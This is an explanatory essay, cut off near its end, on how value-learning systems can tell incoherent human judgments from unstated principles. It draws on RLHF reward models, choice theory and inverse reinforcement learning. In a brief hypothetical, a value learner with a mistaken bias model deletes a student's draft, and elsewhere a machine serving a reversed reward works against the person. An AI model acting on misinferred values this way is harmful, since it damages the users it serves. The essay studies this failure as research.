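# Distinguishing incoherence from hidden principles when learning values from human judgments

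## What is the difference between an incoherent judgment and an unstated principle?

People often judge two similar-looking cases differently. For instance, a person may think it fine to download a film but wrong for a company to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model on artists' work, even though both acts copy a work without paying its maker. The two judgments may be incoherent, meaning that no distinction the person would accept on reflection could make both right. Or they may follow a hidden principle, a distinction that governs the person's judgments but that they have not stated. Philosophers and psychologists study this problem for its own sake, but it is also a practical problem in value learning, which infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements so that a machine can act on it. A machine that learns from this person has to handle the mismatch in some way.

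### The film and the training data

Surveys suggest that the combination is common. In *European Citizens and Intellectual Property* (2023), a survey by the EU Intellectual Property Office, 34% of respondents agreed that it is acceptable to obtain content illegally from the internet for personal use, and 93% agreed that creators should be able to protect their rights and be paid for their work. These add up to 127%, so at least 27% of respondents agreed with both statements.

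Loakman and Lin (2026) report in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* that 90% of 212 members of the public opposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without the owners' consent, and 4% were in favour. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and Reddit, so the percentages can't be generalised to any national population, and they asked about consent, not payment. No respondent answered both surveys as a pair. Still, a third of Europeans excused the download and 90% of Loakman and Lin's public respondents objected to the training, so many people probably hold both views.

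Neither "copying without paying is wrong" nor "copying without paying is fine" fits both of the person's verdicts. The first rule fits only their verdict on the company, and the second fits only their verdict on the film. But the person could be following a slightly longer rule, and at least three such rules fit both verdicts.

One candidate is profit, since the downloader watches the film, while the company sells what it makes from the artists' work. Some artists make this distinction. When Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024), in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, asked 459 artists what would be fair compensation for the use of their work in training, the most common choice (22.8%) was that they did not need to profit but did not want for-profit companies to profit either. Another candidate is power. A columnist in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, wrote, "We bristle at corporate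 extraction, but applaud individual resistance." The last is scale. One download costs a studio at most one sale, whereas AI developers, as Loakman and Lin describe them, collect most of the available web and then compete with the people who wrote it.

The film case and the training case differ in profit, power and scale, so we can't tell from the person's two verdicts which of these matters. To find out, we can use contrast cases, which are pairs that differ in only one feature. Each of the three middle rows below changes one feature of the film case.

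| Case | If profit decides | If power decides | If scale decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person downloads one film and watches it | fine | fine | fine |
| The same person charges the neighbours to watch | wrong | fine | fine |
| A large studio downloads a small director's film for its staff to watch free | fine | wrong | fine |
| A hobbyist's program downloads every film on the site, for no gain | fine | fine | wrong |
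| A company trains a model for sale on millions of works | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Experiments are needed to find out which of these features affect people's judgments. But a self-serving rule also fits the original pair, that copying is fine when I am the one who saves money. It fits as well as profit, power or scale, yet most people would reject it once they saw it written down. So a rule can fit a person's judgments without being a principle they hold. To hold it as a principle, they must also be willing to stand by it after comparing it with their other judgments and adjusting each to fit the other. Philosophers call the end point of this process reflective equilibrium.

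### Five explanations of the mismatch

Five things could explain the two verdicts: a hidden principle, noise (variation that follows no pattern), bias (a patterned departure from what the person values), the lack of any settled view, or an unresolved conflict between two of the person's values. How the person is likely to answer if asked again depends on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Same question repeated | Same case reworded | One feature of the case changed |
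|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answer flips now and then | Flips no more often than on plain repetition | No steady shift tied to the feature |
| Bias | Same answer returns | Shifts in a predictable direction, if wording is the source of the bias | Answer follows a feature the person would disown |
| No settled view | Answers scatter | Answer follows the wording | Answer follows whatever the change brings to mind |
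| Unresolved conflict | Flips in hard cases, holds in easy ones | Leans towards the value the wording mentions | Settles once one value clearly has more at stake |
| Hidden principle | Same answer returns | Same answer returns | Flips when the deciding feature changes, and otherwise holds |

These are tendencies, and a person may show several at once. Repetition is the easiest of the tests to run. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, with the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger study, with 82 participants, people stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three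 pairs that nearly everyone judged alike, and 86 to 88% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Misclicks explain little of this, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Changed answers were associated with slower responses and, more clearly, with choices that participants found difficult.

That pattern looks like unresolved conflict, but noise could produce it too, because a small random disturbance is most likely to change the answer when the options are nearly equal. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulates the two possibilities separately for moral choices. Under response noise, the person's values stay fixed, but their answer can vary when the options are close. Under preference noise, the weights the person gives to different considerations vary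 from one occasion to the next. Boerstler and colleagues have some evidence for shifting weights. Statistical models that they fitted to different sessions of the same participant gave significantly different predictions, and they take this as a sign that people may change how they decide from one session to the next.

Answers can also vary because a person has no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave answers with little relation to each other. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A similar case is the constructed preference, which a person forms when asked, from whatever the question makes salient. Someone who has never thought about AI training might call it wrong when the question mentions struggling illustrators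 and fine when it mentions medical research. These considerations are real, so Ghafouri and colleagues would not discard such answers. They accept a choice made in 75% of contexts as a weak preference.

They also point out that no consistency test can detect when raters understand a word differently. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will judge consistently, and their disagreement will look like a clash of values. The word "copying" could cause the same problem in the running example. A person who takes it to mean passing off someone's work as one's own will see no copying in watching a film, but a good deal in a machine that imitates an illustrator's style. A question that makes the meaning of "copying" clear would then be enough to reconcile the two verdicts, without an exotic principle.

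Bias and hidden principle are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both can produce consistent, patterned answers. In the EU survey, 46% of respondents aged 15 to 24 accepted the use of illegal sources when the price of content is too high, against 18% of those aged 65 or over. Young people may be excusing what benefits them, or they may believe that access to culture should not depend on the ability to pay, and more often face situations where this matters. Loakman and Lin face a similar ambiguity in their study of 76 AI practitioners, 31% of whom favoured training without consent. They raise a possible conflict of interest, since faster development can mean better pay and careers, but they also suggest that practitioners know how slow and costly licensing is.

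Repeating the question would not help with either group, but changing who benefits might. If the young respondent excuses a poor stranger but not a rich friend, ability to pay explains the judgments much better than self-interest does. If the verdict depends on whose money is at stake, the case for bias is strong, though the person could still reply that they owe more to themselves than to a studio. Whether that reply is a principle or an excuse depends on which of its other implications they accept.

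### What a learning system does with the two verdicts

AI developers rarely ask people for their principles. They collect judgments on concrete cases and let a system infer the rest because, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains, people recognise acceptable behaviour much better than they can describe it. This is sensible, but it can leave principles hidden, because the system receives people's judgments without the distinctions behind them.

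The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's ratings or comparisons of its outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial exposure to text, but it remains central to training on preferences.

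Most reward models, according to Lambert, rest on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a single score, r, and makes the chance of choosing option A over option B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Adding the same number to every score does not change these probabilities. Training searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The formula allows for noise, since the lower-scoring option sometimes wins, but it does not separately represent a person who judges by a feature that the scores ignore. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says the model is useful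 because it makes training simple, not because it captures every source of variation in preferences.

A deliberately crude Bradley-Terry model of the running example has one score for "copy without paying" and one for "do not copy". Suppose the person answers 50 questions about downloading films and 50 about companies training AI, and chooses copying in 90% of the film questions and 10% of the training questions. Copying wins 50 times out of 100, so the best fit gives both options the same score. The model then predicts a 50% chance of choosing copying in either case, although the person sees neither case as a toss-up.

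The model's verdict also depends on the mix of questions. With 80 film questions and 20 training questions, copying wins 74 times and scores about 1.05 points higher, so the model rates the company's conduct as acceptable. With the mix reversed, copying wins 26 times, so the model rates the film download as wrong. The person's views are the same in all three versions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result. When no set of scores can reproduce the pattern of choices, training returns the closest pattern that scores can express, giving more weight to comparisons that appear more often in the data.

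A real reward model is less crude because it reads the whole question and can score copying by a viewer separately from copying by a company. With separate scores, the model in the example would recover both verdicts exactly, with copying about 2.2 points ahead for films and 2.2 points behind for AI training. But a model still averages conflicting judgments when the feature that decides between them is missing from what it reads. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such a feature hidden context, meaning information that affects people's answers but does not reach the learned model. The definition covers a rater's income and an unstated purpose, but also irrationality and random error. All of these enter the data in the same form, as choices that one set of scores cannot explain.

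Combining many people's judgments into one ranking, rule or reward is called preference aggregation. RLHF does this whether or not the developers intend it, because they usually train a single reward model on everyone's answers. If fifty people always approve of copying and fifty never do, the crude model gets the same 50% as it does from the one person with two firm and opposite verdicts. Halpern and colleagues note that the standard approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy measurements of one shared truth.

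### Two possible mistakes

A system learning from the two verdicts can mistake a real value for noise, or an error for a value. If the person objects to companies profiting from unpaid artists, and the system treats the mismatch as noise and averages it out, it will act on a rule the person rejects. If the person was instead just excusing a habit, a system designed to fit every answer will learn that copying is fine when it saves this user money, and will apply that rule more consistently than the person ever did.

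Precautions against one mistake tend to make the other more likely. A model with few features averages away real distinctions, while one with many features can fit a distinction to almost any set of answers, including answers that came from fatigue or the wording of the question. More data of the same kind does not solve this, because explanations based on profit, power, scale or self-interest would still fit a thousand more verdicts on films and AI companies equally well.

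Critics say current practice makes both mistakes. Halpern and colleagues observe that when raters disagree, many developers keep the majority's answer and discard the rest as noise, which risks losing values that a minority holds. Ghafouri and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that much of RLHF "models noise as signal". Both complaints can be true of the same dataset, though how much of the disagreement in rating data is error is an empirical question. A reward model can learn people's reactions to a question's wording because it always receives the wording, but it seldom receives their reasons for answering as they did.

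## Can any inconsistency be removed by describing the options more finely?

Choice theorists, mostly in economics and philosophy, have tried to define inconsistency without mentioning reasons. They look only at which options a person picks from which menus, and they call the person inconsistent if the picks break certain formal conditions. Reasonable people seem to break two of these conditions, transitivity and contraction consistency, even though both look so mild that few people would reject them outright. The usual defence of such people is that their options are described too coarsely.

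### Two mild conditions

Transitivity requires that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives the example of John, who prefers tiramisu to panna cotta and panna cotta to cannoli, so transitivity requires him to prefer tiramisu to cannoli. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, mentions a standard argument for transitivity, which is that a trader could drain money from anyone who violates it. If John preferred cannoli to tiramisu, the trader could charge him a small fee to swap his cannoli for panna cotta, a second fee to swap the panna cotta for tiramisu, and a third to swap the tiramisu for the cannoli he started with.

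Contraction consistency, also known as Chernoff's condition, requires that if a person picks an option from a large menu, they still pick it after some of the other options are removed. Formally, let C(M) be the set of options the person chooses from menu M, and let menu A be part of a larger menu B. If x is in both A and C(B), then x must be in C(A). Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, count this among the weakest conditions in the literature.

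*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) gives a simple example of a violation. Offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, someone picks the apple, but offered only the apple and the banana, they pick the banana. The first choice implies that the apple ranks at least as high as the banana, so the apple should have been among the chosen options the second time too. No single ranking of the three fruits fits both choices.

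### The last apple

The best-known reasonable violation comes from the economist Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). In the version that Bhattacharyya and colleagues give, a guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple, and he takes a pear. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. Removing an apple therefore switches his choice to a pear even though an apple is still available, which breaks contraction consistency, as in the banana case. His choices still make sense, because he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind.

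The trouble comes from the word "apple", which covers two things that the guest cares about separately. Once we list them as different options, he has one ranking:

an apple, leaving another > a pear > the last apple

The larger tray offers him the first and second of these, and the smaller tray offers the second and third. He takes the best available each time. Because "the last apple" does not appear on the larger tray, the smaller tray is no longer part of the larger one, so contraction consistency does not apply.

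Some theorists prefer to remove options from the menu. They argue that manners rule out taking the last apple, so a guest with one apple in front of him is really choosing among pears. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people weigh manners against other things. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may take the last mango, although he would leave the last pear. If the option is described as "the last mango", he can still choose it when he wants it enough, but he can't if it has been removed from the menu.

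A menu can also change a choice by giving the chooser information. In a 1957 example from Luce and Raiffa, a customer chooses fish over steak. The waiter then remembers that the kitchen also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the customer switches to steak. In the customer's experience, only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and only good restaurants cook steak well. The customer's tastes stay the same, but their opinion of the kitchen changes. Anyone who saw just the two orders could easily mistake this for a change of taste.

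### Maurice's cycle

Filipović recounts a similar case against transitivity from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay home. He thinks choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured, so he doesn't consider it cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, even though he has a sensible reason for each one.

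Here the option to split is "home". Maurice likes staying at home when it isn't cowardly and dislikes it when it is, which gives a ranking with no circle:

home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice

Filipović points out that such cases are easy to produce, since they require only a consideration that matters in some pairings and not in others. The person who excuses a film download but condemns a company for training on artists' work could be making such a distinction. "Copying without paying" would then cover two different things, as "home" does for Maurice.

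### The emptiness problem

Unfortunately, the same repair is available to people who seem to have no good reason at all. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, but he likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault. None of this has anything to do with returns. Herb can still copy Maurice's defence by splitting Fiat in two:

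Fiat instead of Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat instead of Volkswagen

If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can remove the cycle just by treating "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" as different options. This works whatever the options are.

For choices from menus, an even simpler method is to write the whole menu into every option. "An apple" becomes "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". Each option then occurs on exactly one menu, so choices from different menus never involve the same option. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that it then becomes logically impossible to break contraction consistency or any of the stronger conditions they consider, so these conditions can't separate coherent people from incoherent ones. Philosophers call this the emptiness problem.

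Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a general scheme that includes both the classical theory and the empty one as special cases. For an option x and two menus A and B, the theorist decides whether choosing x from A differs from choosing x from B in any respect that the person's concerns refer to, and counts the two choices as different options only if it does. If menus never make a difference, the result is the classical theory, and the polite guest is inconsistent. If every change of menu makes a difference, the result is the empty theory, and everyone is consistent. The guest's apple falls between these extremes, since what matters is whether another apple remains. But the scheme takes the theorist's decisions as given, so it works equally well for the guest's distinction and for Herb's.

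Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya and colleagues agree, and restate the point as a problem of testing. When someone's choices break a consistency condition, either we failed to describe the options in the way that matters to the person, or the person is choosing incoherently, or both. The choices alone don't show which. Because the person could have any number of concerns that we haven't thought of, an outside observer can never be certain of incoherence. Algorithms that infer preferences from behaviour face the same difficulty.

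They think an observer can say that a person is incoherent, rather than assume that every inconsistency conceals a principle, if the observer's information about the person's concerns is correct and complete. This verdict is weaker than economists have often wanted, but it can still be well supported. If Herb tells us that he cares only about returns, and we have no reason to doubt him, we have good grounds for thinking he has made a mistake.

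### Which differences should count?

Broome used the emptiness problem to attack a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. As Broome (1993) explains in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your little finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. But if people may redescribe outcomes however they like, no combination is ever circular, and the moderate Humean ends up allowing everything. Broome concludes, in a line Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

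Broome's solution is to give up the Humean view. On his view, we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other, which he calls a justifier. The rule can also be stated as a requirement of indifference. People may then distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but they must be indifferent between two outcomes unless a justifier separates them.

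Herb is still inconsistent under both forms if his dislike of certain pairings is not a justifier. In that case, "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are either the same outcome or two outcomes of equal rank, but his list puts one above Renault and the other below it. Maurice can avoid inconsistency if it really is cowardly to refuse the mountains and stay at home, because the cowardice makes staying at home a worse outcome.

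This rule does prevent emptiness, but someone now has to judge which differences make an outcome better or worse. Filipović changes Maurice's reason to show how quickly that becomes difficult. Suppose that Maurice, if he stayed at home, would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to real ones. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse in a way that Maurice can rationally care about, which is the question justifiers were supposed to settle.

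Either answer also has an awkward consequence. If silliness counts, Herb can ask why hatred of a purchase doesn't, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes. If silliness doesn't count, Maurice can ask what he would gain by ignoring something that matters to him. There is also little hope of a fixed list of justifiers, because what counts as cowardly, for instance, depends on culture and circumstances.

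In practice, many of these judgments are easy. Most people would agree that a company's profit could matter to whether its copying is wrong, and that the number of letters in its name could not. Distinctions such as "I am the one who saves money" are harder, because people disagree about whether they matter morally. A system that used Broome's rule would need to know in advance some of the values it was trying to learn, which is a serious difficulty for value learning.

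Other philosophers have looked for a test that needs no outside judgment. In 1996 James Dreier proposed one that uses choices a person can only imagine. Maurice ranks home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he should also prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because turning down mountaineering would make staying home cowardly, but he can ask himself which he would prefer if staying home weren't cowardly. If he would still go mountaineering, cowardice doesn't explain his cycle of preferences.

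Filipović objects that Herb can pass this test too, by saying that he likes Fiat-instead-of-Renault better than Volkswagen. Mamou argues that a person with good reasons can also fail it. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but her reason is that Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home. We would need to split Rome to capture this, so asking her about different ways of staying at home wouldn't reveal her reason. To choose the right imaginary case, we already need a good guess about the hidden distinction. The test is useful for checking such a guess, but it can't show that the distinction is reasonable.

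Mamou prefers to leave the choice of description to a separate theory. Decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything the person cares about, and tests only for consistency given that description. The separate theory would determine which descriptions are acceptable. Filipović replies that Herb cares a great deal about which shares he is turning down, so he will count as consistent under any description that includes everything he cares about. Identifying inconsistency would therefore depend almost entirely on the separate theory, which nobody has supplied. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some domains and not in others. But someone would then have to determine which domains those are, and that is likely to need the same sort of judgment about reasons.

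### Explaining choices by what motivates them

Dietrich and List limit redescription by asking which properties of an option could plausibly motivate a person. This is a question about psychology, not about which preferences are justified. Any option has countless properties, but people consider only a few when choosing. Someone buying yoghurt may care whether it is low in fat, but not whether its label has an odd number of letters.

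Their explanations have two parts. One specifies which properties motivate the person in each context, and the other is a single ranking of bundles of properties, which stays the same in every context. Let P(x, K) be the properties that option x has in context K, and let M(K) be the properties that motivate the person there. The person then perceives the option as the properties that appear in both sets:

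x as perceived in K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K)

An agent chooses the available option whose bundle of properties ranks highest. A property can belong to the option itself, such as being big, or depend on the rest of the menu, such as being the last of its kind. It can also belong to the context alone, such as the presence of chocolate.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four diners. The table applies their rules to two baskets of fruit.

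| Diner | What motivates them | Two small apples and a big banana | The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Politeness first, then size | An apple | An apple |
| Coco | Nothing, unless there is chocolate; then size | Any fruit | Banana |
| William | Politeness first, then size; with chocolate, size only | An apple | Banana |

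Pauline is Sen's polite guest. If we add a second big banana to the first basket, she takes a banana, so she breaks contraction consistency. William breaks it too, because he takes the banana from the larger basket but leaves it when we remove the pear. But Pauline always cares about the same things, one of which depends on what else is in the basket, while William stops caring about manners when he smells chocolate.

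Dietrich and List associate Pauline's pattern with sophisticated choice, such as following a norm, and William's with weaknesses such as framing effects, though they don't claim the match is perfect. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Mamou describes, people considered a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described as 400 certain deaths or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. On Dietrich and List's account, the wording may have changed which properties of the options influenced people's choices, which would explain the reversal but not make it reasonable.

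The framework restricts redescription in several ways. The researcher must first list the properties that might matter, and the person must treat options that share all of them as equivalent. If the list for the fruit baskets contains only size, politeness and the presence of chocolate, the framework cannot explain why someone takes a big apple but never a big banana when there are two of each. Two baskets that offer the same bundles of properties must lead to the same choice of bundle. For example, a person who takes a small apple and leaves the only banana, which is big, must take a small banana when the fruits swap roles. A researcher who says that someone's motives changed between two contexts must point to a listed difference between those contexts.

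These limits are only as strict as the list. If it includes properties such as "being this apple in this basket", every pattern of choice can be explained and the emptiness problem returns. Dietrich and List would leave such properties out unless there were special reasons to include them, because they give no insight into why people choose as they do. They accept that this is an extra assumption, but argue that all sciences need some. When Mercury's orbit failed to match Newton's theory, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier tried to save the theory by postulating an unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. A hidden principle introduced to make someone's judgments consistent could also turn out not to exist.

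Even a sensible list of properties may leave more than one explanation. We described William as a man who forgets his manners near chocolate, but his choices fit equally well with a stable principle that manners don't matter when there is chocolate in the basket. Dietrich and List show that we can always replace the first kind of explanation with the second if we let every listed property motivate the person all the time, though they think the result may be psychologically implausible. They suggest choosing between explanations by looking at what people report about their motives, their physiological responses, and which explanation is simpler. None of this shows whether William would defend his behaviour. A self-serving rule about copying could satisfy all their conditions, since saving money is a plausible motive.

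The framework does let us make predictions. Suppose we have watched Bonnie choose among big and small apples and bananas, and she always took the biggest. If size is all that motivates her, she should take the biggest mango from a basket of mangoes, although we have never seen her choose one. Dietrich and List prove that such predictions are correct when the explanation of the old choices also holds in the new contexts. An explanation in terms of "this apple in this basket" gives no prediction about the mangoes, because none of them has any of the properties it mentions. Similarly, someone who condemns the AI company because it profits should also object when a downloader charges the neighbours to watch a film, whereas "this download is fine and this company is wrong" implies nothing about any other case.

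## Can an algorithm tell error from value by watching behaviour?

Choice theorists could not identify inconsistent choices without judging which differences between options matter. An algorithm that learns values by watching people needs a similar judgment. The usual approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward someone is pursuing from what they do. Most of its methods assume that people pick the best option, or that they pick better options more often but sometimes slip at random. Real mistakes often follow patterns, so an algorithm should ideally learn how people go wrong as well as what they want.

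In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot determine both what an agent values and where it errs. This holds however much behaviour the algorithm sees, and they argue that favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward, R, scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour. It covers everything about how the person chooses, including biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. Applying the planner to the reward gives the person's behaviour, π, which lists what they would do in every situation:

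p(R) = π

The observer never sees the planner p or the reward R. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy π, so watching more behaviour would add nothing. The observer only has to split π into a planner and a reward, but any pair that produces π fits the evidence perfectly.

One version of the running example has just two choices, whether to accept the film download and whether to accept the company's AI training. The person accepts the download and objects to the training. Every pair in this table produces those verdicts.

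| How the person chooses | What the person wants | What a machine serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally | To accept the download and object to the training | Accept the download, object to the training |
| Anti-rationally, always picking the worse verdict | To object to the download and accept the training | Object to the download, accept the training |
| By fixed habit, whatever they want | Nothing | Anything, since no verdict is better than another |
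| Rationally, except that they excuse whatever saves them money | To object to both | Object to both |
| Rationally, except that they condemn whatever a big company does | To accept both | Accept both |

A person with a hidden principle, who rationally objects only to the company, behaves identically to a person with a bias, who wants to object to both but excuses their own savings. A machine can use any row of the table to predict what the person will do, but to serve what the person wants, it has to choose between the rows, which include every combination of verdicts it could give.

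Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can fit any behaviour. For any reward R and observed behaviour π, a planner p that outputs π regardless of the reward satisfies p(R) = π, so the behaviour rules out no reward.

The ambiguity doesn't depend on using a planner as odd as a fixed habit. Suppose the person wants one particular verdict in each of the two cases. There are four possible rewards and four possible behaviours. A planner assigns one behaviour to each reward, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 planners. Whichever reward the person has, 64 of these planners produce the verdicts we saw. If we initially consider all planners equally likely, we therefore learn nothing about the reward from the verdicts.

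Contrast cases don't remove the problem. Suppose the person also objects when a downloader charges the neighbours to watch the film. This suggests that their verdicts depend on profit. But that could be because the person cares whether someone profits, or because the thought of someone making money provokes a resentment they would rather not act on. The first explanation puts profit in the reward, and the second puts it in the planner.

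Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a machine does, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible loss. Since every reward fits the evidence, the machine can't rule that one out.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

When many theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them. They then describe three pairs that anyone can build from the behaviour itself, which they call degenerate:

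- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward made negative

Any pair that fits the evidence gives us π, since we only need to apply the planner to the reward. So a program for the pair becomes a program for the behaviour with a short addition:

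length of π ≤ length of any pair that fits + a little

Each degenerate pair is just π with a short wrapper around it:

length of a degenerate pair ≤ length of π + a little

No pair that fits can therefore be much shorter than the degenerate ones. Preferring short programs gives little reason to reject them, although they give no useful information about what the person values. In the second pair, for example, the person wants to do whatever they do, which is much like redescribing options until everyone is consistent.

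Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible pair of planner and reward from its opposite. If we put a minus sign in front of each, we describe a person who pursues a goal fairly well as one who pursues the opposite goal very badly. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and adding them makes the program barely longer. A machine that served the reversed reward would work against what the person wants.

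These claims hold for any reasonable programming language. We could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible pair, but we would already have to know what that pair is.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that Occam's razor would favour a wrong answer. They argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. One of their reasons is that a sensible pair must specify how large each error is. For example, in an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. In the degenerate pairs the person is either never wrong or always wrong, which takes very little to describe.

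This part of their case is weaker. People's biases also affect their behaviour, so a program for π has to reproduce those effects. If people work roughly as the sensible pair describes, that pair could even be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. But it would be only slightly shorter than the degenerate pairs, because they add so little to the program for π, and a change of programming language could reverse the order.

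### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is compatible with our knowing what people value. We judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and we often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't get from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

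In the running example, one such assumption might be that a verdict is suspect when it saves the person money, which favours self-serving bias as the explanation. Another might be that people mean what they do unless we have a specific reason to doubt it, which favours a hidden principle. Two observers who disagreed about these assumptions could reach different conclusions about the same person, however long they watched.

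Researchers have been studying which assumptions would let an algorithm tell error from value, and how few are enough. The assumptions must be weaker than supposing that people are rational apart from random slips, but stronger than supposing only that the explanation of their behaviour is simple.

### Building the biases in

One option is to write particular biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give too much weight to rewards that are near in time. In a simple version, a reward that is d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. On day 0, the person prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30, because the discounted values are about 3.4 and 3.2. When day 30 comes, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55, so the person takes the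 smaller sum.

Evans and colleagues applied their model to an agent walking to lunch in a small simulated town. The agent ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On the way to the cafe, it took a detour around a donut shop, as someone might if they expected to give in to temptation. A method that allows only for random slips infers that the agent prefers donuts, but their model gave a probability of 0.59 that it prefers the cafe.

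Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% also thought the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so people in general may be evenly split. Human guesses are also an awkward standard, because the judges relied on the same kind of assumptions that are built into the model. Evans and colleagues describe finding an alternative standard as a priority.

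The model treats the agent's preference without discounting as the real one, so a strong desire for a nearby donut counts as temptation rather than a value. That seems right for the modellers' example of a smoker who wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette, but it could be wrong for someone who enjoys living in the moment. The modellers had to decide which preference was real, because the agent's route through town could not show it.

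### Learning the biases from data

People have far more biases than anyone has modelled, and an algorithm that assumes the wrong one can reach strange conclusions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, but an algorithm that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

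Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to rational or we already know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated agent moving around grids, and measured how much reward a machine would collect if it acted on what it had inferred. The method that knew some of the rewards averaged about 90% of the maximum, and the one that started from near-rationality averaged about 86%. With the same kind of neural network, assuming rationality with random slips gave 80%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67%.

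Their results for a perfectly rational agent show how far prediction and understanding can come apart.

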